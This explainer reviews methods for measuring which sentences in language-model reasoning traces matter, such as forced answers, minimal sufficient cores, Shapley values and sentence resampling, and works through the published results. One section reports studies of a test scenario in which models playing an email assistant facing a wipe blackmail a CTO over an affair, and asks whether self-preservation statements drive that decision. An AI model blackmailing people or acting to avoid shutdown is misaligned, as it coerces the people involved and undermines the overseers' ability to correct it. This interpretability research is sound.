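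Rare outcomes are easy to miss at any of these stopping points. A forced answer that records only the most likely option looks the same whether an alternative has a probability of 1% or 30%. Even the 98% rule can miss them with 100 rollouts. If 2% of continuations from a sentence end differently, at least 99 of the 100 will still agree about 40% of the time. An analyst studying a harmful action that a model takes in one run out of fifty could therefore discard the sentences that lead to it.

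A more basic problem is that forcing an answer changes what the model does. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that the added words push the model to commit when it might have kept deliberating. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers predicted the final answer less well than probes did in the smaller DeepSeek models, and that in the 14B and 32B versions these predictions got worse in the second half of the trace. They suspect that the abrupt ending produces text the model would not normally write. Bogdan and colleagues studied the 14B version in *Thought Anchors*, so the forced-answer scores in that paper need particular caution.

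Probes avoid the interruption, but they can also be confidently wrong. On a question about Python 3, a probe on DeepSeek-R1 reached 90% confidence in an answer that was right only for Python 2. At step 38, the model's reasoning distinguished the two versions and the model corrected its answer. Before discarding the steps after a proposed stopping point, an analyst can guard against both kinds of error by letting the model continue normally from that point many times. This takes far less compute than resampling every sentence, and shows directly how often the model would still have changed its answer.

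## What is the smallest set of steps that still gives the answer?

After an analyst discards the steps past a stopping point, many of the remaining sentences may still be unnecessary. The analyst can shorten the chain further by deleting steps from the middle and testing whether the model still reaches the answer.

A set of steps is sufficient if the model gives the answer when it reads only those steps, in their original order. Nikankin and colleagues measure this with K forced answers:

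Sufficiency(T) = (correct answers after reading only the steps in T) / K.

They use K = 5 and accept a set at 0.8, as in their search for a prefix. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) instead check whether the model repeats the answer it gave after the full trace, right or wrong, so their test also works on mistakes. A stricter version requires the probabilities of all the candidate answers to stay close to the original ones, as measured by KL divergence.

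Necessity concerns a single step. The leave-one-out necessity of step t is

Δₜ = ℓ(all steps except t) − ℓ(all steps),

where ℓ is minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the original answer. If deleting a step lowers that probability from 0.9 to 0.3, the step scores ln 3, or about 1.1. A score near zero means that the model does just as well without the step.

A core is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any one step is removed. The smallest sufficient set is always a core, but a trace can have many cores of different sizes.

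### Deleting one step at a time

An analyst would have to test every subset of steps to be certain of finding the smallest sufficient one. A trace of 144 sentences, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, has 2¹⁴⁴ subsets, or about 2 × 10⁴³.

Greedy backward elimination is the usual substitute. It starts from the full trace and tries deleting each step in turn. Of the deletions that leave a sufficient set, it makes the one that harms the answer least, then repeats this with the remaining steps. It stops when any further deletion would lose the answer. The first round takes 144 tests, the second 143, and so on, for at most 10,440 in total. If half of the steps can be removed, the total is 7,884. At five sampled answers per test, the maximum is 52,200 short answers, compared with 14,400 for the forced-answer scores in *Thought Anchors*.

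Chowdhury and Manocha prove that this procedure always ends in a core, but the core may not be the smallest one. Suppose a trace contains a wrong intermediate result and a later sentence that corrects it. Deleting only the correction may lead the model to follow the error, and deleting only the error may leave a correction that confuses the model. In that case neither deletion passes the test. The greedy procedure never tries deleting both sentences together, so it keeps them even if the model would do well without them.

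A method that needs less compute measures each step's necessity once, then deletes the least necessary steps first without recalculating. With half of the steps removed, it kept the model's original answer in 70% of cases on average across four benchmarks, compared with 79% for greedy elimination and 47% for random deletion. Recalculating helps because a step's importance depends on which other steps remain.

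### Duplicate steps

Take a trace with three steps, again about the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666:

> A. In decimal, the number is 419,430.
>
> B. 6 × 69,905 = 419,430, which confirms the conversion.
>
> C. 2¹⁸ is 262,144 and 2¹⁹ is 524,288.

Suppose the model answers 19 whenever it has C and at least one of A and B, and fails otherwise. Deleting only A or only B doesn't change the answer, because both contain the same number. Both therefore get a leave-one-out score of zero, although the model can't reach 19 without the number they share. Greedy elimination keeps one of them, but which one depends on the order of deletion.

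| Step | Effect of deleting it alone | Core if A goes first | Core if B goes first | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | Deleted | Kept | 1/6 |
| B | 0 | Kept | Deleted | 1/6 |
| C | 1 | Kept | Kept | 2/3 |

The last column splits the credit with a formula from game theory. The Shapley value of a step is its average contribution when the analyst adds the steps back one by one, over every possible order of adding them:

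φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S of steps that do not include step i, n is the number of steps, and v(S) is 1 if S is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. With three steps there are six orders. Step A completes a sufficient set only in the order C, A, B, and step B only in the order C, B, A. In the other four orders C completes it. A and B therefore get 1/6 each, and C gets the remaining 2/3.

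Gao (2023) proposed using Shapley values in the post *shapley value attribution in chain of thought* to get a more detailed picture of how information flows through a chain. The motivation was that language models, especially larger ones, sometimes seem to ignore parts of their reasoning. Gao warned that the analysis was less rigorous than it should have been.

A commenter on Gao's post objected that Shapley values assume steps can be added in any order, while a language model's output depends on their order. The objection is only partly right, because the analyst can put each restored step back in its original place so that the model never processes shuffled text. But the model does process many fragments, such as step C by itself, so the values depend on how it handles text it would almost never generate.

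The exact calculation needs every subset, so it takes as much computation as the exhaustive search for the smallest set. Sampling makes it feasible, since averaging over 100 random orders of 144 steps takes 14,400 tests. In *SalaMAnder*, Xin, Shen and colleagues developed a more efficient sampling scheme for worked examples in prompts. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* uses a simplified causal model instead, and the number of forward passes grows only linearly with the number of units.

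Real traces contain enough duplication that most tests on single steps fail to show which steps matter. Nikankin and colleagues deleted one step at a time, replaced it with filler of the same length, paraphrased it, or replaced its activations with an average from other contexts, leaving the rest of the trace intact. In the vast majority of cases, none of these interventions meaningfully changed sufficiency. They attribute this to redundancy in the traces, so they search for sets of steps instead.

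Because the result depends on the order of elimination, an analyst can also run it many times with different orders and record how often each step survives. If adding steps never hurts, the steps that appear in every core are exactly those that the model needs even when it keeps all the others. A step that appears in about half of the cores, such as A or B, probably has a substitute, and the analyst can look for it.

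### Cores in long traces

Nikankin and colleagues searched for cores in the traces of five open reasoning models on MATH-500 and HARP, a larger collection of human-annotated mathematics problems. Sufficiency alone would let a trivial set win, such as the single sentence "The answer is 19". They therefore added a second condition, attainability, which requires that the model could plausibly have written the shortened text. It relies on perplexity, which is low when the model gives each token of a text a high probability and high when the text is unexpected. With all perplexities measured after the question,

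Attainability(T) = 1 − [PPL(T) − PPL(full trace)] / [PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full trace)].

The full trace scores 1, the bare correct answer scores 0, and a set of steps must score at least 0.8. For example, if the full trace has a perplexity of 1.5 and the bare answer has a perplexity of 11.5, the shortened text can have a perplexity of up to 3.5.

This condition is fairly loose. Thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 gave cores of similar size, and only 0.99 made them clearly larger. Perplexity is also an average over tokens, so one sentence that gives away the answer would barely change it if most of the other sentences were ordinary. To handle that case, the method removes shortcut steps before the search. A sentence counts as a shortcut if it is sufficient by itself, contains the correct answer in the box that models use for final answers, or has wording such as "Therefore, the answer is".

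Removing the shortcuts left only 1,022 traces sufficient, out of 3,014 correct HARP traces from the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that had passed the earlier filters. The smaller DeepSeek models also lost about two-thirds of their traces. In many traces, the sentence that states the answer probably also contains the last calculation, as in "400 divided by 16 is 25", so the filter deletes both. In the remaining traces, the model can do the last step itself while answering, so the core sizes may not hold for the excluded traces.

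To decide what to delete first, Nikankin and colleagues build an influence matrix with one entry for each pair of steps. They feed the trace to the model, add up the probabilities of all the tokens in a later step j, and calculate how sensitive that sum is to small changes in the input embeddings of an earlier step i. Embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the network. The entry is

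I(i, j) = ‖∂(Σ Pₜ) / ∂Eᵢ‖,

where the sum runs over the tokens t in step j, Eᵢ holds the embeddings of step i, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares. One backward pass through the network gives all the entries for one later step, so 144 steps take 143 passes, because the first step has no earlier ones.

A gradient on fixed text captures only direct effects, but the analyst can use the matrix to chain them. The search starts from the last step of the shortest sufficient prefix. It adds the earlier steps that together account for a set share of the influence on that last step, then does the same for each step it has added. The share starts at 10% and rises until the collected steps are sufficient and attainable. A second stage ranks these steps by their average influence on later ones and tries to delete them, starting with the least influential. If a deletion fails,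 the step goes back to the end of the queue. The search ends when no remaining step can be deleted.

For comparison, Nikankin and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro choose and rank the steps from the text alone. In a third variant, they tried deleting steps in random order. The table gives the average size of the core as a percentage of the sufficient prefix.

| Model | HARP: gradients | HARP: random | HARP: Gemini | MATH-500: gradients | MATH-500: random | MATH-500: Gemini |
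|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 23.0 | 26.2 | 31.7 | 30.8 | 33.4 | 42.5 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 26.4 | 29.7 | 41.0 | 22.1 | 26.0 | 31.4 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 27.0 | 29.2 | 41.4 | 23.1 | 24.8 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek 14B | 28.1 | 32.1 | 40.7 | 27.8 | 30.0 | 41.6 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 26.3 | 24.1 | 35.3 | 18.0 | 21.8 | 34.1 |

The cores made up 18–31% of the prefix with the gradient ranking, 22–33% with random order and 31–43% with Gemini's ranking. For the HARP traces, which had between 96 and 191 steps, multiplying the averages gives gradient-based cores of roughly 14 to 17 steps, few enough for an interpretability researcher to study by hand.

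Random order produced smaller cores than gradient-based order in one case, OLMo on HARP. The paper gives the gradient-based cores for that case as 26.3% in this comparison but 20.1% elsewhere, which would reverse the result. Its figures for the other models on HARP also differ by one to four points.

In either case the gradients help little. Cores found with the gradient ranking averaged 25.3% of the prefix over the ten cases, compared with 27.7% for random order, a difference of one or two steps on a 60-step prefix. Most of the reduction must therefore come from testing each deletion. The small difference also suggests that many traces have several different cores of about the same size, in which case whether a step ends up in the core depends partly on the order of testing. Nikankin and colleagues tried to sort core steps by their function and found no clear pattern. A random sample of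 steps from gpt-oss-20b's cores included "Let's compute vectors" and "sqrt(3481) =?", while the steps they classed as removable included complete calculations.

Sampling noise may also shrink the cores. If the model answers correctly from a set only 60% of the time, the set still has about a 34% chance of passing a test that requires at least four correct answers out of five. Failed deletions go back into the queue, so borderline ones get several chances to pass. The procedure then returns its final set without testing it again. Random order skips the first stage, so it tries more deletions, which could explain part of its good result.

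### What the 46% and 65% figures mean

Chowdhury and Manocha ran greedy elimination on four models and six benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and common sense. On average, they removed 46% of the steps, and the model kept its original answer in 86% of cases. The rule they describe only allows deletions that preserve the answer, so the second figure should be 100%, and they don't explain the gap. If the answers involved some randomness, a deletion could have preserved the answer when first tested but changed it when they measured again.

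The 46% figure rose to 51% when each step was a sentence and fell to 33% when it was a paragraph. It was 34% under the stricter test, which limits the change in the answer probabilities to a KL divergence of 0.05.

Their traces were also unusually short because their prompts asked for numbered steps. The averages ranged from about 7 to 14 steps, with an overall mean of 9.9. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model wrote 12.3 steps per trace in their experiments and 86.7 in those of Nikankin and colleagues. The cores contained 7.3 steps in the first case and about 11 in the second, if one multiplies the averages. However, the first core is 59% of the trace and the second is about 12%. The number of steps in a core therefore seems more informative than the percentage, which depends heavily on how much else the model writes.

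Chowdhury and Manocha also found that the three most necessary steps held 65% of the total necessity, and they conclude that a few steps provide most of the support for the answer. In a trace of 9.9 steps, any three steps would hold 30% if necessity were spread evenly. But some variation in the scores is expected, so the three highest, chosen after measuring, would hold more than 30% anyway.

A better comparison is a stick broken at nine random points. On average, the longest of the ten pieces makes up 29% of the stick's length, the three longest 63%, and the five longest 82%. Chowdhury and Manocha report the same 29% and 82% for the top one and top five steps. The match is looser on individual benchmarks. The top three steps held 64% on MATH-500, compared with 54% for a stick in 13 pieces, and 59% on graduate-level science questions, compared with 71% for a stick in 8 pieces. Overall, the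 top three steps' 65% share is about what random variation between ten steps would produce, so it is weak evidence that reasoning depends on a few special steps. Leave-one-out scores also miss duplicates, as Chowdhury and Manocha acknowledge, so a result that appears twice may not count toward the total.

### Changing the numbers or replacing the step

Deleting a step leaves a gap in the text. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, mostly avoid this by changing the numbers in a step by up to three in either direction, and delete a step only if it has no numbers. They then make the model answer right after the step and record the probability it gives to the answer that the full trace led to. They test all four combinations of the step intact or altered and everything before it intact or altered.

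Suppose the step repeats a result that already appears in the context. The four probabilities might then be:

| | Step intact | Step altered |
|---|---|---|
| **Context intact** | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Context altered** | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The difference in the first row measures necessity, which is zero here because the model can take the number from the context. The difference in the second row measures whether the step can lead the model to the answer when the context is unreliable, and it is 0.7. The true-thinking score is the average size of the two differences:

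TTS = ½ (|0.9 − 0.9| + |0.8 − 0.1|) = 0.35.

The second row thus credits a duplicate step, while a leave-one-out test would not. Because of the absolute values, a step also scores high if it pushes the model away from the answer.

Most scores were very low. For the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on AIME problems, the mean was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Larger models tended to have fewer low scores, but on MATH problems about 35% of the steps by Kimi-K2.6, a model with around a trillion parameters, still scored 0.005 or less. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. Most were intermediate calculations, and some were checks. When the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps in another large model's traces, accuracy on MATH stayed close to the original, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

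These results show that the score can identify text the model doesn't need for its answer, but "decorative" is too strong a word for some low-scoring steps. Early in a trace, the model often can't give the right answer in any of the four conditions. All four probabilities are then close to zero, and so is the score, however much later steps build on the step being scored. This may partly explain why later steps scored higher on average. Plans are likely to score low too, as in other tests based on forced answers.

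Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replace the step and let a model write the rest of the trace again. They start from a trace that leads to the correct answer and go through its steps in order. For each one, a model writes an alternative with a different meaning and continues from there k times. A second model then judges each new trace for coherence and sound logic as well as for its answer. The score is

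PNS ≈ 1 − (average judgment over the k continuations),

where PNS stands for the probability of necessity and sufficiency. If the continuations usually succeed without the original step, its score is low and the algorithm drops it.

On MATH-500, the algorithm cut the traces of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, from 50.3 steps to 11.0. On the harder AIME problems, it cut them only from 108.7 to 76.7. Accuracy rose from 87.6% to 94.3% on MATH-500, but the algorithm is given the correct answer, so the increase doesn't show that the model would reason better by writing less.

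Zhao and colleagues object that Yu and colleagues always leave the earlier steps intact, which corresponds to only the first row of the table above. A step that repeats an earlier result would again look unnecessary. Letting the model continue also changes what the score measures. A low score means that the model could have reached the answer by another route, even if the step was essential to the route it took.

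### What a core can show about the original trace

Nikankin and colleagues suggest that a core may be more informative than the full trace for studying a model's internal computation. But the model never wrote the core, and a sufficiency test shows only that its steps contain enough information for a reader, which could be a different model, to find the answer. When Chowdhury and Manocha gave cores to models from other families, those models reached the same answer in 85% of cases, compared with 88% for full traces and 64% for random sets of steps of the same length. This is good evidence that the cores contain the right information, but it also means that a core reveals little about how a particular model used its own trace. Chowdhury and Manocha describe their aim as behavioral, not mechanistic.

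A model may also compute the answer differently when it reads only the core. If the deleted text contained a short calculation, the model may redo it in its activations, whereas in the original run it could have copied the result from the text. A step may therefore be removable even though the original run used it. Someone who traces circuits on the shortened text could find a mechanism that the model did not use the first time. It is safer to use the core to choose where to look and to make the measurements on the full trace.

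Even then, a core can leave out important decisions, such as the sentence where the model decides to convert 66666 to decimal. That sentence caused the model to write the arithmetic, but once the converted number is in the text, the model can reach the answer 19 without it. Elimination will therefore usually delete the sentence and keep the arithmetic.

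## Which steps change the course of the reasoning?

Resampling can measure the effect of a decision such as converting 66666 to decimal, because the model continues from just before the decision and may take a different step. The test is causal because the model would repeat its earlier computations if given the same text, so two runs with identical text up to some point are in the same state. Only random sampling then determines which sentence comes next in each run, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or a placebo.

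### Forks at single tokens

Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, applied this test to single tokens. At each position in a finished answer, they had the model complete the text many times from each likely alternative to the token it had chosen. They looked for forks, which are positions where the outcomes differed greatly. Surprisingly, some of the forks they found were at punctuation marks.

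*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) used a much cheaper signal, the entropy of the model's probabilities for the next token:

H = −Σ p(w) ln p(w),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens w. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token and ln 2, or about 0.69, when two tokens are equally likely. Most tokens in the traces had an entropy close to zero. The uncertainty was concentrated in a minority of about 20%, many of them words that open or connect lines of thought, such as "however" and "suppose". The researchers then trained models with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and updated them only on this minority. The models did at least as well as with training on every token.

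So the choices at high-entropy tokens seem to matter on average, but high entropy does not make a particular token a fork. A model can assign similar probabilities to "So" and "Thus" and reach the same answer with either. A change of approach also usually takes more than one token to express. In the trace about 66666, the decisive sentence starts with "Alternatively", but that word alone doesn't determine which method the model will use.

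### Replacing a whole sentence

Bogdan and colleagues therefore resample whole sentences. To score a sentence S, they cut the trace just before it and have the model write 100 continuations, each of which begins with some replacement sentence T and runs to a final answer. They also collect 100 continuations that start just after S. From the first group, they keep only the rollouts where T differs in meaning from S, then compare the final answers of the two groups. The result is the sentence's counterfactual importance:

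importance(S) = D[ p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A) ],

where D is the KL divergence, A′ is the final answer after a replacement, A is the final answer after the original sentence, and T ≉ S means that the two sentences differ in meaning.

Suppose that 90% of the rollouts answer 19 and 10% answer 20 when the original sentence stays, while only 30% answer 19 and 70% answer 20 after a different one. The importance is then

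0.3 ln(0.3 / 0.9) + 0.7 ln(0.7 / 0.1) ≈ 1.03.

If an answer appears only after replacements, the formula gives infinity, so the analyst has to add a small number to every answer's count first.

Bogdan and colleagues use a small embedding model to judge whether two sentences differ in meaning. The model turns each sentence into a list of 384 numbers, and cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 for identical directions. A replacement counts as different if its similarity to the original is below 0.8. This threshold is the median similarity between originals and their replacements, so about half of the replacements in the whole dataset count as different.

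Without this filter, the score would also include replacements that repeat the original sentence's meaning. If half of the replacements in the example were paraphrases that led to the same answers as the original, 60% of the unfiltered rollouts would answer 19, and the score would fall from 1.03 to 0.31. In general, if a share d of the replacements differ in meaning and the rest behave like the original, the unfiltered score is at most d times the filtered one. Bogdan and colleagues write that the unfiltered score may overestimate sentences whose replacements are often similar to the original, but by this arithmetic it should underestimate them.

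Embedding models capture topic and wording better than exact numbers, so the filter may treat a replacement that swaps two digits in a calculation as the same sentence, even though the error could change the answer. The filter also leaves few rollouts for sentences that the context largely determines. Replacements for uncertainty management and plan generation sentences often had a different meaning, while those for active computation and problem setup sentences did so less often. Bogdan and colleagues warn that estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 10 different replacements remain.

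### Plans and second thoughts

In the 20 mathematics traces, plan generation and uncertainty management, which includes backtracking, had higher counterfactual importance than fact retrieval and active computation. Self-checking scored lower, and stating the final answer scored lowest. Under forced answering, active computation had ranked first. Bogdan and colleagues call the sentences with outsized influence thought anchors. A second model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama that DeepSeek had trained on its reasoning traces, gave a similar ranking by counterfactual importance on the same ten problems.

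A calculation can have low counterfactual importance and still be indispensable, because the model nearly always carries out a plan once it has written it. An interpretability researcher should look at the steps that remain after deletion to learn how the model multiplies, and at the steps with high counterfactual importance to learn why it multiplied at all.

Position may also explain part of the ranking. Early sentences have more of the trace left to influence, while self-checks and final answers come late. Problem setup, which mostly comes near the start, scored fairly high although it seldom involves a decision. The finding may also be specific to mathematics. The post *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* applied the method to legal reasoning and reports that the anchors there were mostly sentences that retrieve facts. That would make sense if a legal question depends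 more on which facts the model brings up than on its choice of procedure, but ten mathematics problems and one small replication are too few to show how general either pattern is.

### The turn at sentence 13

In the trace about 66666, no other sentence has a higher counterfactual importance than sentence 13 (counting from 0), where the model suggests calculating the value in decimal and then working out how many bits that number needs. Earlier, the model multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20 in sentence 8, and repeats that answer in sentence 11. The share of rollouts that end in the correct answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13. Forced answering does not detect this rise.

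Expected accuracy was still falling at sentence 12, which contains a plan to check the result by converting the number or looking for leading zeros. Either check leads to 19, so the model often did not carry out the plan successfully. A reader might have chosen this sentence instead, because the plan is already there. Bogdan and Macar, in a shorter account of the research, warn that people who judge importance by reading a trace will often miss the most influential sentences.

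Bogdan and colleagues list five sentences that the model wrote at position 13 in other rollouts:

| Replacement at position 13 | Final answer |
|---|---|
| Looks at the first digit, 6, and writes it as 0110 | Wrong |
| Tries converting the number to decimal first | Correct |
| Tries converting the first few digits to binary | Wrong |
| Thinks about the conversion process | Wrong |
| Tries converting the number step by step | Correct |

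The first replacement contains the leading zero that explains the puzzle, but the rollout ended in a wrong answer. The second has nearly the same meaning as the original, so an ideal filter would remove it. If the embedding model scored their similarity just below 0.8, the replacement would stay in the comparison and make sentence 13 look less important than it is.

After sentence 13, the model reaches 419,430 in sentence 32 and 19 bits in sentence 41. It then identifies the conflict with its earlier answer, repeats the conversion, and suggests in sentence 66 that leading zeros don't count. By sentence 71, it has still not settled which answer is correct. The rollouts all give the same answer only after sentence 73, more than 30 sentences after the correct answer first appeared.

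### Which later sentences a step brings about

The same rollouts can also show how one sentence affects another. Let F be some later sentence in the original trace. The importance of S for F is

importance(S → F) = P(F appears | S stays) − P(F appears | a different sentence replaces S).

F counts as appearing in a rollout if any sentence there has a similarity of at least 0.8 to F. A positive value means that S makes F more likely, and a negative value means less likely. The analyst only has to search text that the model has already generated, without sampling more.

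Bogdan and colleagues give examples from a trace in which a model works out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the 488 pages of a book. The model counted 48 fours in the units place instead of 49, so it got a difference of 89 instead of 90. Writing down this difference raised the probability of the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" by 0.24. The remark in turn raised by 0.32 the probability that the model would go through each step again. An earlier sentence that added up all the 4s lowered the probability of a late check of the hundreds place by 0.22.

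The analyst can thus follow how a wrong result led to doubt and the doubt led to checks, even though the checks did not correct the answer. But each value combines direct and indirect effects, which is one reason Bogdan and colleagues also look for links through attention. Some of the values they report are as small as 0.06, which is hard to distinguish from noise with 100 rollouts on each side unless the later sentence is very rare. And because a trace has thousands of sentence pairs, some much larger values will also arise by chance.

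### When the removed content comes back

When a sentence is removed, the model often expresses the same idea a little later, because the prompt and earlier text that made the idea likely are still there. The similarity filter checks only the replacement sentence, so a rollout in which the idea returns two sentences later still counts as one without it. The rollouts with and without the sentence then end similarly, and the sentence appears to have no effect.

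Macar and colleagues ran into this problem with a test scenario from Anthropic's research on agentic misalignment, or harmful behavior by models that act on their own. The model plays Alex, a company's email assistant, in a session that begins at 4:53 p.m. Alex learns from its inbox that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him. For each of four reasoning models, Macar and colleagues collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and drew 100 rollouts per sentence. Another language model sorted the responses into six types, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Ordinary counterfactual importance was about the same for every category of sentence.

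They therefore measured resilience, the number of rounds of resampling that a sentence's content survives. In each round, the analyst resamples from the sentence and finds the sentence in the new text that is closest in meaning. If it is close enough, the next round starts from there. Suppose sentence 20 is a statement about survival. After the first resampling, a similar statement appears at sentence 26, and after resampling from there, another appears at sentence 31. The third resampling produces no match, so the resilience is 2.

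The procedure also yields rollouts from which the content has disappeared entirely. Macar and colleagues use them for a stricter measure, which they call counterfactual++ importance:

importance⁺⁺(Sᵢ) = D[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

The only change is that every sentence from position i onward, not just the replacement, must differ in meaning from the original sentence.

Self-preservation statements, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after about one to four rounds. They scored only about 0.001 to 0.003 on the stricter measure of importance. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens Kyle, scored higher. Macar and colleagues conclude that the self-preservation statements are more likely to be rationalizations than causes of the blackmail, and that the decision comes from spotting the leverage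 and planning to use it.

The low score for self-preservation is fairly convincing evidence that the self-preservation sentences themselves have little effect. Two samples of 100 rollouts from the same distribution, with two equally likely outcomes, would show a KL divergence of about 0.01 on average, so scores of 0.001 to 0.003 are no evidence of an effect. Inserting extra self-preservation statements also left the rate of blackmail almost unchanged. But the emails about the wipe stay in the prompt during all of these tests. A model could respond to the threat without writing that it wants to survive, and removing the sentence would not remove that motive. Macar and colleagues describe the result as a null finding and do not claim that it settles whether models act to preserve themselves.

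The high score for plans is harder to interpret. A model can hardly write a blackmail email without first writing something like a plan for one, so rollouts with no such sentence anywhere are likely to end without blackmail almost by definition. The stricter measure may therefore partly reflect the absence of blackmail itself. Self-preservation statements don't have this problem, because a model can leave them out and still send the threat.

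### Replacements that the model writes itself

An analyst can insert a sentence and see what follows, rather than wait for the model to change course. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written it at that point. Macar and colleagues obtain such edits by sampling many candidates for the next sentence and keeping those with the meaning they want to test. Off-policy edits include handwritten sentences and sentences from another model or another context.

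The comparison of off-policy and resampled sentences used the blackmail scenario and a related one about whistleblowing. The inserted sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern, mentioned consequences, suggested an alternative, called for a pause or questioned the plan. Off-policy sentences mostly had effects near zero on the final decision. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and, for some targets, eliminated the harmful behavior. The pattern was similar whether the sentences were inserted at the five most important positions or at random ones.

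The next table covers only the text immediately around each insertion. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the inserted sentence but continued with its plan.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Mathematics: no effect | Mathematics: plan shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
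| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences shifted the immediate plan only about three points more often than handwritten ones. The large difference in final decisions must therefore arise mainly later in the trace, or from how the plan shifts rather than how often. In their slides on the paper, Macar and colleagues suggest that text from outside the model's distribution triggers error correction, so the model ignores or overwrites a sentence that doesn't fit.

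Two examples from Macar and colleagues suggest that resampled sentences may also work better than handwritten ones partly because they say something more relevant. After a passage about who holds the passcode for the wipe, the handwritten sentence "Actually, I'm not sure about this" had no effect. After a far-fetched idea about how someone might interfere with the passcode, the model's own sentence "However, that's speculative" led it to a different plan. The model's sentence objects to something specific, unlike the handwritten one, which could appear anywhere. Macar and colleagues also gave an AI agent access to the model's token probabilities and let it build insertions. These too had less effect than resampled sentences, so making a sentence probable is not enough.

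Mathematics did not follow the pattern. Handwritten sentences shifted the plan most often there, and resampled ones were the most likely to have no effect. The average effect of resampled sentences was still somewhat stronger, at 3.84 on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with 3.49 for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues think corrections in mathematics may depend less on context; a reminder to check a calculation, for example, fits almost any calculation.

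These results matter for tests that delete a step or alter its numbers, because both edits often leave text that the model would rarely have written. If the model compensates for the edit, an influential step can look unimportant. On-policy edits avoid this problem, but they can only test sentences that the model sometimes produces. If the model expresses doubt at some position once in a hundred tries, the analyst needs to sample about a hundred candidates to get one example. This is practical because each candidate is only one sentence long.

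### What the rollouts cost

Continuing to a final answer is far more expensive. In the average trace of Bogdan and colleagues, a rollout from a typical sentence has about 2,100 tokens left to write, half the length of the trace. The total is

144 sentences × 100 rollouts × 2,100 tokens ≈ 30 million tokens

for one trace, or roughly 7,200 times its length. The rollouts that start after one sentence also serve as the replacements for the next, so the analyst does not have to pay for two groups at each position. Stopping once more than 98% of rollouts agree saves some of the total.

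Doubling the length of a trace doubles both the number of sentences and the number of tokens left after each, so the number of tokens to generate grows with the square of the length. At the same number of tokens per sentence, a trace of 100,000 tokens would require generating about 17 billion. At a dollar per million tokens, the short trace would cost $30 and the long one $17,000. Macar and colleagues name the computation required as the main limitation of their approach and consider it better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model while it runs.

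The simplest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer rollouts. The table shows how much precision this loses for the average trace, assuming half of the replacements pass the filter. The last column is the 95% margin of error for a change in one answer's share when that share is around 50%.

| Rollouts per sentence | Different replacements | Tokens for one trace | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
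| 400 | 200 | 121 million | ±8 points |
| 100 | 50 | 30 million | ±17 points |
| 20 | 10 | 6 million | ±38 points |
| 10 | 5 | 3 million | ±54 points |

With 20 rollouts, an analyst could find a step that raises the share of correct answers from 30% to 90%, but would miss most smaller shifts. Even with 100 rollouts, about seven of 144 sentences without any effect would exceed the 95% margin by chance. Since KL divergence can't be negative, noise also raises the scores on average, most strongly where few replacements pass the filter. It makes sense to run a first round of rollouts for every sentence, then many more for the sentences that seem to matter.

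Resampling at fewer points also saves tokens. If the analyst resamples at every tenth sentence, the first pass takes about 3 million tokens, and a second pass can examine each sentence in the interval with the largest change. But opposite changes within one interval cancel out. In the trace about 66666, accuracy fell over sentences 6 to 12 and recovered at sentence 13. An analyst who measured it only before sentence 6 and after sentence 13 would see only the net change and might never look inside that interval. Scoring whole paragraphs carries the same risk.

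Macar and colleagues also tried spreading the rollouts over many traces. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open model, decide whether a job candidate should get an interview. For each résumé and each of four candidate names, they generated 500 traces and resampled only once from each sentence. They then grouped similar sentences for each résumé into 32 clusters and calculated the average effect of a cluster C:

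Effect(C) = average over sentences s in C of [p(yes | text up to and including s) − p(yes | text before s)].

For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the share of yes decisions by 7.5 percentage points. For another, mentioning that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points. Ranking sentences by their correlation with the decision would have given a very different order. Traces with the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" end in a no 99% of the time, but the sentence has almost no effect because the decision has already been made by then. This design does not save compute overall, since 500 traces with one rollout per sentence need about five times as many rollouts as one trace with 100 per sentence. Its advantage is that the estimates apply to statements that recur across traces, but it would not reveal a turn that happens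 in only one of them.

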